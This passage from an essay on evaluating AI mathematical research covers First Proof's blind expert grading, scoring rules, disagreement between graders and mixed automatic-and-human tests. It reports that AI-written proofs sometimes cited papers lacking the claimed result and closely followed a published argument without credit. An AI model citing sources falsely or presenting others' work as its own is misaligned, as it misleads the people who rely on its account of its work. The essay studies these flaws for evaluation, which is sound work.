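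They tested only mathematics, and they warn against using the method where mistakes don't have witnesses. For the driving charge, a critic could prove that the opinion invented a source. But a judge couldn't confirm, by looking at one paragraph, that the opinion gives too little weight to people who can't afford the charge, so an opinion with no provable mistakes could still be bad advice.

### What a preference for checkable questions leaves out

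A designer who follows the seven questions will keep choosing tasks that have witnesses or exact values, so the test will gradually shift towards them. Epoch AI's open problems similarly lean towards combinatorics and number theory. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, RealMath, which leans towards fields with "constructive" theorems, such as probability and statistics.

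The drift also favours some stages of research over others. Before Grigori Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture, William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new kind of dynamics. A test made up of well-defined problems can reward work like Perelman's final proof but not Thurston's contribution.

Training may widen the gap, because automatically gradable problems are also convenient for reinforcement learning, so models get extra practice on the kind of question used in the tests. Higher scores may then be weak evidence that models have become better at explaining an idea, developing a theory or giving advice.

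### Proofs read by experts

First Proof, the project that Abouzaid and colleagues started, has models write proofs and people check them, despite the effort this takes. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but not published. There is no fixed marking scheme, because a problem can have several correct proofs.

The first ten problems, in February 2026, were an informal trial. For the second ten, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four AI systems themselves and recruited 30 experts to grade the results without knowing which system wrote each proof. Two or three experts read each of the 39 proofs and rated it essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or not worth saving. An error counted as minor only if the reader was so sure a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to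 check the correction. At least one system passed, with one of the top two ratings, on seven of the ten problems.

The readers found faults that they would have missed by checking only the final answer. Proofs often explained routine steps in great detail but rushed the hardest one, or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. On a problem about Möbius bands, all three passing proofs closely followed a published argument by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem, without properly crediting it. On a probability problem, the readers gave an explicit counterexample to a lemma that one system's proof depended on. Reading a whole proof may therefore also give experts a witness, but they have to find it themselves.

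For the third set, in October, First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). ProofCouncil, a system that calls several models many times, got nine of the ten problems right. GPT-6 Astra got seven, MerLean got four, Anthropic's Siege got three, and Humanize, which uses an open-weight model, got none.

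A system could decline a problem and score zero, as Siege did five times. If a right proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting raises the expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this scoring makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the test. It also warns against pooling the second and third sets, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

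The separate scores show that a correct solution can still have inadequate citations or poor exposition. First Proof (2026) reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative scores for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct. A test that checked only for a valid proof would have missed both weaknesses.

First Proof still covers only part of research. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI systems can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

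### Readers, and mixed tests

Expert reading is slow, and readers do not always agree. GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts in October cost $36, but grading all five systems took thirty experts two days. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) excluded one system's proofs from the second set and kept only the others on which the readers agreed, which left 16 of roughly 29. Some of the disagreements may have been about whether an error was minor or major, but a designer should still plan for at least two readers and publish how often they agree.

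AI judges are cheaper, and their consistency is easy to measure. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test on open scientific problems, GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. This doesn't make GPT-6 Astra the more accurate judge, because it let no submission past the second of three criteria, and a judge can be perfectly consistent by rejecting everything.

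Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that AI labs have flooded mathematics with papers that people can hardly follow, so readers may be the scarcest resource.

A mixed test uses human readers only for what a program can't grade. IMProofBench, which Abouzaid and colleagues describe, has subquestions that a program can grade, while experts read the full proofs. The same plan works in other fields. A software test can run every submitted input automatically and have engineers read a sample of the explanations. A policy test can use a program to check citations and sums and leave the weighing of interests to experts.

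Even a small sample is useful. Suppose a model gets 300 of 400 checkable questions right, and experts read the reasoning behind 40 of those 300 answers, chosen at random. If they find the reasoning unsound in ten, the share among all 300 is probably between about 12% and 38%. That range is too wide to separate two similar models, but it is enough to show that the 75% score overstates how often the model reasons its way to the answer. The tester should report the score and the experts' findings separately, because in a single average a high score could hide poor reasoning.
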